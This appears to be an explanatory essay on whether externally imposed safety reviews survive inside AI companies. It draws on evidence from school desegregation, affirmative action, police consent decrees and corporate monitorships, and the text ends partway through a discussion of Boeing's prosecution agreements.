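# Do externally mandated safety reviews survive inside AI companies?

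## What an imposed safety review is, and what it would mean for one to survive

An imposed safety review is a safety, security or privacy review that an outside authority requires a company to carry out. The authority may be a court, a regulator, a prosecutor, an attorney general or a legislature. Typically, a product team has something ready to launch, and someone must first assess in writing what harm it could do.

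The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, imposed such a duty on the social network X when it built functions of the AI chatbot Grok into its service there. X had to assess the risks of any Grok function with a critical impact on its risk profile and send regulators the report before deployment, as the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* explains. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced those risks. Opening an investigation does not establish that X broke the law, though the Commission said the risks seemed to have materialised.

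Officials outside the company write the requirement for a safety review, but people inside the company have to carry it out. The officials move on to other cases, while the people doing the review work alongside colleagues who want to ship. How well the review holds up depends partly on the legal instrument behind it.

### The instruments that can impose a review

A review's mandate is the order, agreement or law that requires the review. The enforcer is the court, agency or attorney general that can act if the company breaks the mandate.

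A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023) defines it as a negotiated resolution that is enforceable through a motion for contempt. A settlement that stays out of court is slower to enforce because the other side has to sue for breach of contract, as the National Health Law Program points out. With a decree, a judge has already approved the terms and can go straight to deciding whether the company broke them.

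An agency order comes from a regulator, which in the United States is often the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the procedure in FTC (2025), a company that settles signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review. The Commission then takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the order final. FTC orders on privacy and data security often require an assessor, an outside firm that reports periodically on the company's programme.

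Prosecutors have two instruments of their own. Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), they file a charge and drop it later if the company meets certain conditions. Under a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they file no charge and the agreement stays between the parties, so courts have little or no role. Morford (2008), in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, set these definitions for the Justice Department because lawyers and courts had been using the terms loosely. Judges have only a small role in DPAs too. A federal appeals court has held that they may not reject a DPA because they disagree with the prosecutors' charging decisions.

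Many such agreements, and some decrees, require a monitor, an outside person or firm that checks for a fixed period whether the company is meeting its obligations. Under the Morford memo, the monitor works for neither the company nor the government and cannot give the company orders. The company may reject a recommendation, but the government should then learn of the refusal and the company's reasons.

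In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General, the state's chief law officer. The memorandum is a contract in which the Attorney General agreed, on conditions, not to object to the company's restructuring (California Attorney General, 2025). *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) describes concessions secured over a year and a half of investigation and negotiation. The safety review OpenAI promised counts as imposed because the company was bargaining with an official who could have obstructed the restructuring.

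A statute applies to every company that meets its criteria, whether or not the company has done anything wrong. Examples include the Digital Services Act and California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers follow their own published safety frameworks.

| Instrument | Who enforces it | What a breach costs | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | The court, usually on the other party's motion | Contempt of court | The court ends it, or revises it when circumstances change |
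| Agency order (FTC) | The agency, by suing in federal court | Up to $53,088 per violation, plus injunctions | After a set term, or earlier if the agency sets it aside |
| DPA | Prosecutors | Prosecution on the charge already on file | The term runs out; prosecutors may extend the monitorship or stop early |
| NPA | Prosecutors | A new charge | As for a DPA, but with no charge to drop |
| Memorandum with an attorney general | The attorney general, by going to court | No fixed fine in OpenAI's case | In OpenAI's case, only if both parties consent in writing |
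| Statute | The agency or official that the statute names | Whatever the statute sets; under the Digital Services Act, up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Repeal, or a higher law that overrides it |

A large AI developer could easily pay the FTC's maximum penalty for a single failure, even one that lasts a whole year. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* notes that each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation, so a year would cost at most about $19.4 million. The maximum has not changed since 2025, because a government shutdown left statisticians without the inflation data for an increase, as Vought (2026) told federal agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The FTC becomes a serious threat if it can persuade a court to count a great many violations or to issue an injunction.

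Contempt gives a judge more options, and the range of possible sanctions is wide. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Everything You Need to Know about Consent Decrees*, which covers police departments and jails, mentions that a court could in an extreme case hand control of a department to another party. It is hard to picture a judge doing that to a software company.

The last column of the table matters at least as much as the penalties, as an FTC case involving AI shows. In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool for generating consumer reviews. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the reversal a year later, on December 22, 2025. By then the White House had told the agency to re-examine its existing orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In the FTC's *Order Reopening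 and Setting Aside Order*, the new majority concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. Rytr agreed to the reversal, which needed no court approval. The Rytr order contained a ban and no review, so the case offers no evidence on how reviews fare inside companies, but it does show that an agency can later undo its own order.

A company that wants to loosen a consent decree has to convince a judge. In *Rufo* (1992), the Supreme Court required a "significant change in circumstances", and in *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004) it again relied on courts' power to modify decrees as circumstances change. *Rufo* concerned a jail, however, and Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found that lower courts disagreed about how far its flexible test applied outside institutional reform. A corporate decree may therefore be harder to reopen than a decree over a jail. Statutes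 are also exposed to politics. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* links the FTC's reversal to an executive order of the same month on federal pre-emption of state AI laws.

### Voluntary promises and official inspections

Most AI developers review their products voluntarily. An imposed review differs in that the company cannot drop it without someone else's permission. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features and later went into bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the objection of 40 attorneys general that the measures were incomplete, that nothing compelled the company to keep them, and that a buyer could reverse them. Even if the restrictions were good, they would last only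 as long as the owner wanted them.

An imposed review also differs from a regulator's own inspection in who judges the company. In an inspection, officials ask the questions and judge the answers. The FTC, for example, can demand documents, testimony and written answers, and can go to court if the company refuses. In an imposed review, the company's own staff, or someone the company pays, does the judging. Insiders understand the product and can see it before the public does. However, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, a guide for courts and litigators, expect companies to have incentives to sideline court-imposed governance while technically satisfying its terms.

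The two arrangements can overlap. X had to carry out the risk assessment, and the Commission's investigators then examined whether it had done so.

### Four tests of survival

If "survive" meant only that the meetings go on, nearly any review could manage it. Morford drew a more useful line when he asked monitors to evaluate whether a company had both adopted a compliance programme and effectively implemented it. For a safety review that distinction breaks down into four tests:

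1. The review still takes place. Someone carries it out at the points where the mandate calls for it.
2. It covers the decisions that the authors of the mandate meant it to cover, including those that the company has since renamed or moved to another team.
3. It can change those decisions. The reviewer has stop power, meaning the authority to delay, change or block a release, and the product teams believe that the reviewer would use it.
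4. It outlasts the supervision that created it. The work continues after the monitor leaves or the order expires.

The tests get harder to apply as they go on. A calendar and meeting minutes are enough to settle the first. The second requires comparing everything the company launched with what the reviewers saw. The third is harder to judge because a reviewer who never blocks anything may be powerless, or may work with teams that fix problems early to avoid a fight. Drafts that changed between the review and the launch are better evidence than a count of vetoes. The fourth takes years to apply, and a review that stops because the company has left the business in question has not failed it. Morford allows a monitorship to end early in that situation.

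The tests can give very different results for the same review, as an invented example shows. Larch sells a chatbot tutor to schools. After a complaint about the tutor's answers to distressed pupils, Larch signs a three-year settlement that requires a child-safety committee to review every "new product". The committee meets each month and keeps careful minutes, so Larch passes the first test. But Larch ships nearly everything as an update to the existing tutor, including a voice mode and a memory of past conversations, so in the second year the committee sees only three of forty launches. It receives the papers for those three after the sales team has promised schools a date, and the launches go ahead despite the objections recorded in its minutes. Larch dissolves the committee within a month of the settlement's expiry.

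Larch's committee met on schedule throughout those three years, but it was a hollow review, one whose meetings and documents continue but which no longer changes what the company does. This happened without anyone at Larch breaking the settlement, mostly because the settlement used the words "new product".

### Why the evidence has to come from other fields

Imposed reviews in AI companies are too few and too recent to answer the question on their own. Chapman and colleagues analysed nearly 100 remedies, including FTC decrees, public health litigation and civil rights settlements, for lessons that courts could apply to social media and chatbot companies. They could learn little from chatbot cases because the first one, against Character.AI and Google, had settled before trial. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) reports a court-appointed monitor at Character.AI,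 but that monitor's job is to review the proposed sale of users' chat data. In Florida, monitorships for companies whose chatbots play a part in crimes are still a proposal, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The OpenAI memorandum is barely a year old. The FTC's privacy order against Meta has run longer, but it concerns personal data.

Schools, police forces, banks and manufacturers have decades of experience with outside supervision. The failures of that supervision are probably a better guide to AI than its successes, because most of the ways AI differs from these fields make the reviewer's job harder.

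The most obvious of them is speed. A software company may change its product every week, while a school district redraws its attendance zones only occasionally. Chapman and colleagues warn that feature updates and redesigns can make parental controls obsolete or harder to reach, and a review tied to a named product can lose its effect in the same way. Speed mainly makes the second test harder to pass. It also helps observers, because a company with dozens of launches a year builds up a record quickly, and they can see within months if a review has stopped covering those launches.

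Language models are also hard to inspect. A monitor at a bank can pull a sample of transactions and compare each one with the rules, but a language model has no equivalent records to check. Its behaviour changes with the wording of a request, the result of a safety test depends on how hard the testers tried, and the developers cannot fully explain why the model answers as it does. A reviewer without staff and computing resources will end up relying on measurements made by the people under review.

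Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Morford wanted a pool of at least three qualified candidates where practicable, none with ties to the company that would lead a reasonable person to doubt their impartiality, and a promise that the company would not employ the monitor for at least a year afterwards. Accounting and anti-bribery work have large professions to draw on, but many of the people who can judge whether an advanced model is dangerous work for one of a few developers, used to work for one, or might like to. An enforcer may therefore have to accept less expertise to get complete independence, or risk appointing an expert who will later work with the people under review.

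## What happened in schools, workplaces and police forces after supervision ended

Researchers have followed some American schools, employers and police departments for years after courts and agencies stopped supervising them. Schools gradually became more segregated again, employers kept increasing their share of Black workers, and results varied among police departments.

One possible explanation for the difference is that some reforms outlast supervision because they become routine. Once an organisation has trained people, hired staff or built systems, going back would be harder than carrying on. Other reforms should fade because people in or around the organisation still have a reason to do what those reforms prevent.

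### Schools drifted back

After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), federal courts ordered many school districts to integrate their schools, for example by redrawing attendance zones or busing children to schools further away. Three Supreme Court decisions in the early 1990s made it easier for districts to leave court supervision, and judges released them at different times over the next two decades.

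Courts released school districts from supervision at different times, so researchers could compare districts that had left with districts that had not. *Brown Fades* (Reardon, Grewal and colleagues, 2012) examined more than 200 medium-sized and large districts released between 1991 and 2009. Segregation rose gradually in those districts relative to the ones still under court order. The rise was steeper in the South, in elementary grades, and in districts whose schools had been least segregated just before release. *Post Brown vs. the Board of Education* (Lutz, 2005) had already found a "gradual, moderate increase" in segregation after courts dismissed desegregation plans, which is well short of a return to the separate schools of the early 1950s.

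The pressure towards segregation came largely from housing. Black and white families still tended to live in different neighbourhoods, and a desegregation plan had to offset that pattern every year. Once the order ended, a school board could increase segregation by assigning children to the nearest school, even if nobody on the board wanted that result. Elementary schools usually serve smaller areas than high schools, which may be why segregation rose more in elementary schools.

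The main threat to this reading is that judges did not release districts at random. The released districts may have been heading for more segregation anyway, perhaps because their populations were changing. The bias could also run the other way if judges picked the districts most likely to keep their schools mixed. Segregation rose more in the least segregated districts, which is consistent with court orders having prevented the most segregation there, but unusually low figures also tend to move back towards the average. Even so, schools provide some of the best evidence available, because the studies cover many districts over a long period and Reardon and colleagues compared released districts with districts still under supervision.

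### Employers carried on

From 1965, Executive Order 11246 required companies with sizeable federal contracts to make "good faith" efforts to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 had to write a plan with goals and timetables for each workplace and update it every year. The duty ended when the company no longer held a federal contract. Thousands of workplaces therefore came under supervision and later left it, mostly for commercial reasons.

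Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, tracked workplaces through the staffing reports that larger employers sent to the government between 1978 and 2004. His main sample was 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped, which he compared with about 162,000 that never held a contract. He used an event study, which estimates a separate effect for each year before and after a change. The comparison removes regional trends and fixed differences between workplaces.

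Before the first contract, the Black share of employees at future contractors followed the same trend as the share at other workplaces. It then began to climb from around 13.5%, and five years later it was about 0.8 percentage points higher, or roughly one more Black worker at an average workplace of 170 employees. In the five years after the last contract ended, the share rose by a further 0.8 points. Growth slowed from about 0.32 points a year shortly before supervision ended to about 0.17 afterwards, although Miller found little or no slowdown in a smaller sample that he could observe in every year.

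Miller found little evidence that employers kept going because they hoped to win another contract. Four years after losing a contract, a former contractor had only about an 8% chance of gaining one in the following year, yet the Black share was still rising. It also rose at much the same rate whether or not the workplace later won another contract. Fear of inspectors is an equally poor explanation, since officials reviewed only about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004. By 2001 they had barred just 43 companies from federal contracts, out of an estimated half a million or more that had held one since 1972.

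Miller's explanation is that employers had invested in better ways of choosing staff, which he calls "screening capital". An employer under pressure to hire more widely might train recruiters, develop job tests or build links with schools and employment agencies. Those investments help it find good workers outside its usual networks, so it has little reason to abandon them when the rule lapses. If he is right, hiring is a clear example of a reform that becomes routine, but the evidence for the mechanism is only suggestive. Earlier researchers had found that regulated employers used more screening methods. Miller found that Black workers made up a larger share of a workplace's staff as it grew, which fits his explanation because larger employers tend to screen more. He did not directly observe the former contractors' screening methods, and he could not rule out other mechanisms, such as managers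 changing their minds about Black workers after employing more of them.

Workplaces also shrank after their contracts ended, which could have raised the Black share of employees if other employees left faster. Miller therefore looked separately at workplaces that grew and those that shrank, and found similar results in both.

The size of the original effect is harder to settle. Kurtulus (2016), using some of the same data, found an increase of less than 0.1 points, which disappeared within about four years of a firm becoming a contractor. The Richmond Fed explains that she compared current contractors with all non-contractors, including former contractors. If former contractors still hire differently, that comparison hides part of the effect. Miller's approach avoids this problem, and his finding that the effect persists after contracts end suggests that former contractors do still hire differently.

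Later data pose a more serious challenge. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), a Census Bureau working paper, applied an event study based on Miller's to the years 2000–2014 and found no effect on the employment or hiring of any minority group. This suggests that the same rule can lose its effect while still in force, leaving no effect to persist after it ends. Perhaps most employers had adopted better hiring methods by then, or had learned to write the plans without changing how they hired. The result does not overturn Miller's findings for earlier decades.

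### Police departments diverged

A 1994 law allows the U.S. Department of Justice to sue police departments that have a pattern of unlawful conduct. Most cities settle and typically agree to new policies, training and systems for holding officers to account, often under an independent monitor. Supervision normally ends once the department has complied with about 95% of each requirement for two years.

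Powell, Meitl and Worrall's *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (2017) counted civil rights suits involving 23 police departments, brought under the federal statute that lets people sue officials for violating their rights. It found modest reductions in these suits. Press coverage quoted in Improving Police's *Federal Consent Decrees* (2017) put the average maximum reduction in risk at up to 36%, usually while the decree was in effect. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the findings, *John L. Worrall*, adds that the protection may not last.

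It is hard to tell how much of the reduction the decrees caused. All 23 departments went through federal reform, so the study had no similar departments outside the programme for comparison. Federal officials also tend to step in when a department is at its worst, so some improvement might have followed anyway. The number of suits depends on lawyers and publicity as well as officers' behaviour.

*Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2015) used more direct measures, including complaints and the use of force. Of the 24 departments that came under federal oversight between 1994 and 2008, 11 had reached substantial compliance, and only three of those were willing or able to provide usable data.

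| Department | Federal oversight | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1997–2002 | Allegations against officers averaged 822 a year over the next six years, up from 556 during oversight. Annual use-of-force incidents rose from 1,033 in 2003–2005 to 1,427 in 2006–2012. |
| Washington, DC | 2001–2008 | Misconduct allegations rose from 771 in 2007 to 1,259 in 2009. Payouts in force-related lawsuits, leaving aside mass protests, kept falling. |
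| Cincinnati | 2002–2007 | Allegations of excessive force fell by 36% between 2006 and 2012. Use of force fell by 46% between 2002 and 2012. |

Pittsburgh's police department shows how misleading a short follow-up can be. Researchers from the Vera Institute of Justice visited about a year after the decree ended and found the new training, regular inspections and system for spotting problem officers still running. They concluded that the decree had dramatically changed the department's culture. But very few of the officers they surveyed thought the reforms had improved performance, and many resented the process. In 2006 a new mayor replaced the police chief who had championed the decree. Use of force then rose, and the department disciplined fewer officers over the following years even though complaints had increased.

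Cincinnati had the same kind of federal agreement and did much better. Complaints fell even though the reform let people file them by phone or email, and anonymously. The city had also signed a separate settlement with community groups and the police union, which covered a wider range of police work. A complaints authority that the city created during the reform was still investigating allegations in 2012, so outside scrutiny continued after the federal monitor left. That may be why the gains lasted, but Chanin treats the cause as an open question.

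Chanin makes no causal claims about any of the three cities. He had little data from before the reforms and no comparison departments, and a change of chief or a budget crisis could explain some of the trends. The departments that shared data may also differ from the eight that did not. Walker, reviewing the wider research, concludes that decrees have generally achieved significant reforms, with some erosion in certain departments. His evidence for the erosion comes from very few cities, since he cites only Chanin and a review of the Washington police. The federal government's withdrawal from police decrees in 2025 may eventually provide more cases to study.

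### Washington kept its rules but weakened its reviews

*The Durability of Police Reform* (2016), a review by the Office of the D.C. Auditor, is the most detailed account of a police department after its monitor left. It examined Washington's police department seven years after federal oversight ended, when the department had no legal duty to keep the reforms. Michael Bromwich, the department's former monitor, led the review, so he knew the department well but was also judging how well his own project had lasted.

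Much of the reform had lasted. The department's policies on force still largely matched the 2001 agreement, and the reviewers saw no sign that excessive force had returned as a problem. Officers intentionally fired their guns 28 times in 2001, 31 times in 2007, seven times in 2010 and 15 times in 2015, so nearly all of the fall came after the last full year of monitoring. The reforms may have taken time to work, or something else may have caused the fall.

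The department's own checks on force held up less well. Under the agreement, officers had to report every use of force, and a specialist team investigated the most serious incidents. Reporting rates did not become high until about 2006. In 2008, the year the monitor left, the department began narrowing the kinds of force that officers had to document and investigators had to examine. It also merged the specialist team into its internal affairs division, and the quality of investigations declined. The narrower rules made the figures for less serious force harder to interpret, so outsiders could no longer easily tell whether the reform was working.

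The department disagreed outright with 10 of the reviewers' 38 recommendations, although four of those concerned a programme that it thought was too new to judge. A police chief might reasonably prefer to spend investigators' time on the most serious cases, but the reviewers thought the changes had damaged the department's ability to manage the use of force.

Later reviews support the reviewers' concern. The Office of the D.C. Auditor's *The Metropolitan Police Department* (2021) examined the department's investigations of four deaths in 2018 and 2019. FOX 5 DC's *New DC police ‘use-of-force’ report says ‘weaknesses’ in department have ‘gotten worse’* reported that the earlier problems had deepened. The acting police chief responded that the auditor had confirmed the force in those cases was justified. That may be true, but the investigations could still have been poor, and a department that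 investigates poorly will struggle to recognise unjustified force. In September 2025, the Office of the D.C. Auditor's *MPD Implements Policies on Use of Force Investigations; Use in Practice Uncertain* (2025) reported that the department had written new rules for its investigations, but it was unclear whether investigators consistently followed them.

Chanin describes a similar decline in Arizona's juvenile prisons. Federal oversight ended in 2007, and a later examination found that the prisons had slipped in suicide prevention and education, both central to the original reform.

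### How well the hypothesis holds up

In the 1970s, federal courts imposed racial hiring quotas on many police departments. Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal studied the effects in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* (2008), using data on 140 employment discrimination lawsuits. According to Miller's summary of the later published version, the Black share of officers stopped growing when the court orders ended but did not fall. Police departments thus kept the hiring gains made under court orders, while Pittsburgh and Washington let some controls on officers' conduct weaken.

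This fits the hypothesis. Staff are costly to replace, which is one reason the reform lasts, but some of the apparent persistence may just be delay. Police officers tend to have long careers, so a department could return to its old hiring habits as soon as a court order ended and its workforce would still look much the same for years. Delay cannot fully explain Conrad Miller's result, because the Black share of employees at the workplaces he studied kept rising.

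Two police departments fit this pattern less well. Pittsburgh had made its reforms routine and supported them with training and a computerised system, but a few years later officers were less likely to face discipline. Routines seem to last when the people who run them find them useful. Employers could benefit from better recruitment, whereas many Pittsburgh officers saw the decree as a burden, and the new leadership had other priorities. Cincinnati is the opposite kind of exception, because its officers surely still faced situations in which force was tempting, yet they used less of it. Continued outside scrutiny or support from the city's leaders could explain this, but three departments are too few to separate those explanations.

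This reasoning also risks being circular, because once a reform has faded, it is easy to find a pressure that could explain why. A fairer test would measure the pressure before supervision ended and then predict which reforms would fade. School districts come closest to allowing this, because researchers can map where families live before a court releases the district. For police departments and employers, the classification relies much more on judgement after the fact.

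Given those limits, the hypothesis works best in a narrower form. A reform is likely to last if the people who must carry it out would choose to continue it, or if somebody else can still make them. Costly equipment and trained staff help, but people may not use them as the reformers intended.

### Which pattern a safety review resembles

A safety review that delays profitable releases probably has most in common with school desegregation. The pressure to launch returns with every new model, just as housing patterns undermine a desegregation plan every year. Product managers can feel this pressure without wanting to harm anyone, because each delay costs the company revenue or gives a competitor time. When supervision ends, the company can go back to launching when the product team is ready.

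Washington's police department kept its rules on force, but it narrowed what officers had to report and weakened the team that investigated them. Safety reviews at an AI company might begin to weaken in a similar way, if the company kept its safety policy but sent fewer launches to review and gave the reviewers less time. An outsider who read only the policy would not see the change.

Parts of a safety review could still become routine. Automated tests that catch embarrassing faults save engineers trouble, so a company that has trained people to run them may keep doing so, much as Miller's employers may have kept their better hiring methods. Using the power to delay a launch, however, costs the company money each time. After supervision ends, a company might therefore keep running its tests but no longer be willing to act on bad results.

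None of these studies followed a product safety review inside a company, so applying their findings to AI companies is an inference from similar incentives. AI companies compete to release new products and can lose customers to rivals that review less. School boards and police departments do not face this competition, so a safety review could fade faster than desegregation did. But a dangerous release can also bring lawsuits and drive customers away, which gives a company a reason to keep its review that school boards never had for keeping their schools integrated.

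## How corporate monitorships and deferred prosecution agreements have held up

Companies that settle criminal cases resemble AI developers more than school boards do. Since 1993, American prosecutors have tried to reform such companies through deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, sometimes with a monitor on site. The first large study of those monitors, published thirty years later, found that companies broke the law less often while the monitor was there, but it found no clear benefit afterwards.

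### A count of agreements, but no measure of success

For much of that time, the Justice Department could not tell whether its agreements worked. *Corporate Crime* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 152 agreements signed by September 2009. Prosecutors signed four agreements in fiscal year 2003 and 38 in fiscal year 2007, but the department kept no central list. When a congressional committee asked for every agreement since January 2003, the department supplied 76, while GAO counted 99 for the same period.

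GAO suggested judging an agreement by whether the company offended again and whether it met the agreement's terms. Officials and companies saw problems with counting new offences. They questioned whether an agreement over commodities fraud had failed if the company later paid a bribe abroad, and whether an offence by one dishonest employee at a multinational should count. The Justice Department also said it had neither the resources nor the responsibility to monitor companies after their agreements ended, so it was not checking whether reforms lasted.

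Whether companies met the terms of their agreements was easier to measure. One senior official took the rarity of breaches as a sign that the agreements were reforming companies. GAO knew of one company that prosecutors had taken to court for breaking its agreement, and two whose agreements they had extended. But prosecutors decide whether a company has broken its agreement, and finding a breach reopens a case they thought they had settled. Breaches could therefore be rare because companies comply or because prosecutors are reluctant to declare them.

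Of the 12 judges who answered GAO's questions, ten had received nothing from the monitor during the deferred prosecution agreement. Ten of the 12 had dismissed the charges after prosecutors or the monitor reported that the company had complied, and they described no checks of their own.

The department accepted GAO's recommendation to measure results. In December 2010 it produced a first annual report, which gave the number of agreements that had ended successfully and unsuccessfully that year, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. This improved record-keeping, but prosecutors still judged whether their own agreements had succeeded.

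### Why outsiders cannot check the monitors' work

Monitors' reports could have answered many of these questions, but according to *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023), most are never made public or are released only with heavy redactions. One reason is that they may contain trade secrets.

Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, has studied this secrecy for years. *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, which she wrote as Root, explains that publication would put an extra check on the company's reforms, while confidentiality encourages employees to speak frankly to the monitor. Courts had mostly deferred to the government's preference for confidentiality. Her later article, *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023), focuses on publishing the results of monitorships. That seems a sensible compromise, since the public can learn whether a company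 fixed its problems without reading what each employee told the monitor.

After a customer of the bank HSBC asked to see the report by the bank's monitor, a trial judge ordered the release of a redacted version. The government and the bank appealed. Garrett (2016), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Professor Brandon L. Garrett in Support of Appellee*, argued that the monitorship raised issues of great public importance, but the appeals court kept the report sealed in 2017.

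Secrecy makes it hard to learn from past monitorships. A company with a new monitor cannot read how earlier monitors handled similar problems, and researchers have to infer what happened from later penalties. Martinez (2026), in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, warns that without clearer standards and ways to measure changes in behaviour, monitorships could become "costly symbols of accountability".

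### What repeat offences can and cannot tell us

Because the reports are closed to the public, critics have instead counted the companies that faced new charges. *Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool, 2019), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found 38 companies that faced a new federal criminal case after signing a DPA or NPA. Of those, 24 received at least one more such agreement. The report drew on a public database of corporate prosecutions maintained by Jonathan Ashley and Brandon Garrett, the law professor who wrote the HSBC brief. It found only seven cases in which the Justice Department punished a company for breaking its agreement, and only three of those companies (UBS, Barclays and Aibel Group) faced full prosecution.

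Those figures are good evidence that prosecutors rarely carry out their threat, but much weaker evidence that the agreements fail to change companies, partly because the companies that sign them tend to be very large. Between 2004 and 2009, the Justice Department's Criminal Division, which handles more of the big multinationals, signed 44 agreements and brought 38 corporate prosecutions, while local federal prosecutors signed 94 agreements and brought 1,659 prosecutions.

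A larger company is more likely to reoffend because it has more people who might break the law. Suppose that every 10,000 employees commit one serious offence every twenty years. A company with 200,000 employees would have one offence a year, and a company with 2,000 would have one a century. An agreement that halved the larger company's rate would be a great success, but the company would still offend every two years and appear on any list of repeat offenders.

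The number of recorded offences also depends on how thoroughly the monitor investigates. The monitor at the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the original case, and the chief executive lost his job. A less diligent monitor might have missed the violations, leaving the company with a cleaner record.

Finally, a raw rate, like the count of lawsuits against police departments, has no comparison group, so it cannot show how the same companies would have behaved if prosecutors had taken them to trial or left them alone.

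### Fewer violations while the monitor was there

Gallo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by looking only at companies with agreements. Of 193 agreements that listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019, 59 required a monitor. The researchers counted each company's penalties from 47 federal agencies, for offenses ranging from bribery to pollution, and compared how that count changed at companies with and without a monitor.

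Companies with a monitor had 18–25% fewer violations than companies without one while the monitor was on site. The difference was at least as large when the researchers matched companies on their finances and the terms of their agreements. After the monitor left, the researchers found no significant difference. In their simplest estimate, the reduction shrank from about 23% during the monitorship to about 9% afterwards, but the 9% figure is too imprecise to rule out either a worthwhile lasting benefit or no benefit.

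The reduction is also smaller in absolute terms than it sounds. Gallo and colleagues estimate eight to twelve fewer violations per company, but they applied the percentage reduction to a company's total over twenty years, while a typical monitorship lasted 31 months. If violations were spread evenly, the average company would have avoided only one or two during its monitorship.

Prosecutors tend to assign monitors where the offence was more serious and the company did not come forward itself, but companies with and without monitors had followed similar trends before their agreements, which makes comparing them more credible. Other regulators might also have been less vigilant while a monitor was present, so that fewer violations came to light. Inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency did not fall significantly, although the estimate was about a fifth lower among companies that the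 agency ever inspected. That estimate stayed almost as low after the monitor left, so a change in inspections would not explain why violations rose again.

The researchers also tried to measure whether monitors changed companies' attitudes by scoring how often executives used words related to ethics and compliance when answering questions on calls with investors. Scores rose at monitored companies. The estimated improvement was 0.26 to 0.31 points during the monitorship and 0.27 to 0.34 afterwards, though the later estimates were less certain. The paper concludes that the improvement faded after the monitor left, but these figures do not show that. Executives may have kept talking about compliance after violations had returned to their old level, which would be a small example of what sociologists call decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal procedures and its actual work.

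Experienced monitors and longer monitorships were associated with more lasting improvements in these scores, but the researchers found no such link with violations. They studied only 59 monitorships, so they could easily have missed a link.

A monitorship typically cost the company $30 million to $50 million, and monitored companies later applied for fewer patents than unmonitored ones. Managers therefore had reasons to resume their earlier practices once they could.

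Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, studied listed companies that settled between 2003 and 2018. Those that signed a DPA or NPA were less likely than those that pleaded guilty to face another criminal prosecution or an enforcement action over their accounts, but they were more likely to break other federal, state and local regulations. Whether the agreements look successful therefore depends on the measure used. Prosecutions are probably the less reliable measure, because the department that signed the agreement also decides whether to prosecute again.

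Averages like these show little about what happens inside a company. Boeing, Carnival and Wells Fargo have unusually full public records, and each was supervised in a different way.

### Boeing: three years without a monitor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that it had deceived regulators about a flight-control system later implicated in both crashes. They put the case on hold for three years under a deferred prosecution agreement.

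Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. It also had to improve its compliance programme and report to prosecutors on its progress. The agreement did not require an independent monitor.

On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate programme for preventing and detecting fraud. The breach concerned fraud controls rather than the faulty panel. Even so, Boeing had reported on its own programme for three years, and prosecutors declared it inadequate only after the term ended.

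In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He objected to a provision on diversity in choosing the monitor, and to how little say the court would have over the monitor's selection and work.

The Justice Department then changed course. On May 29, 2025, while it was cutting back on monitors and ending some monitorships early, it signed a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) with Boeing and asked the judge to dismiss the charge. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that later reviewed the case, put the cost to Boeing at $1.1 billion, including $455 million for the company's own compliance, safety and quality programmes. Boeing could now choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor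 (Fortune, 2025). Experiments with auditors suggest that people report less candidly on a company that picks and pays them.

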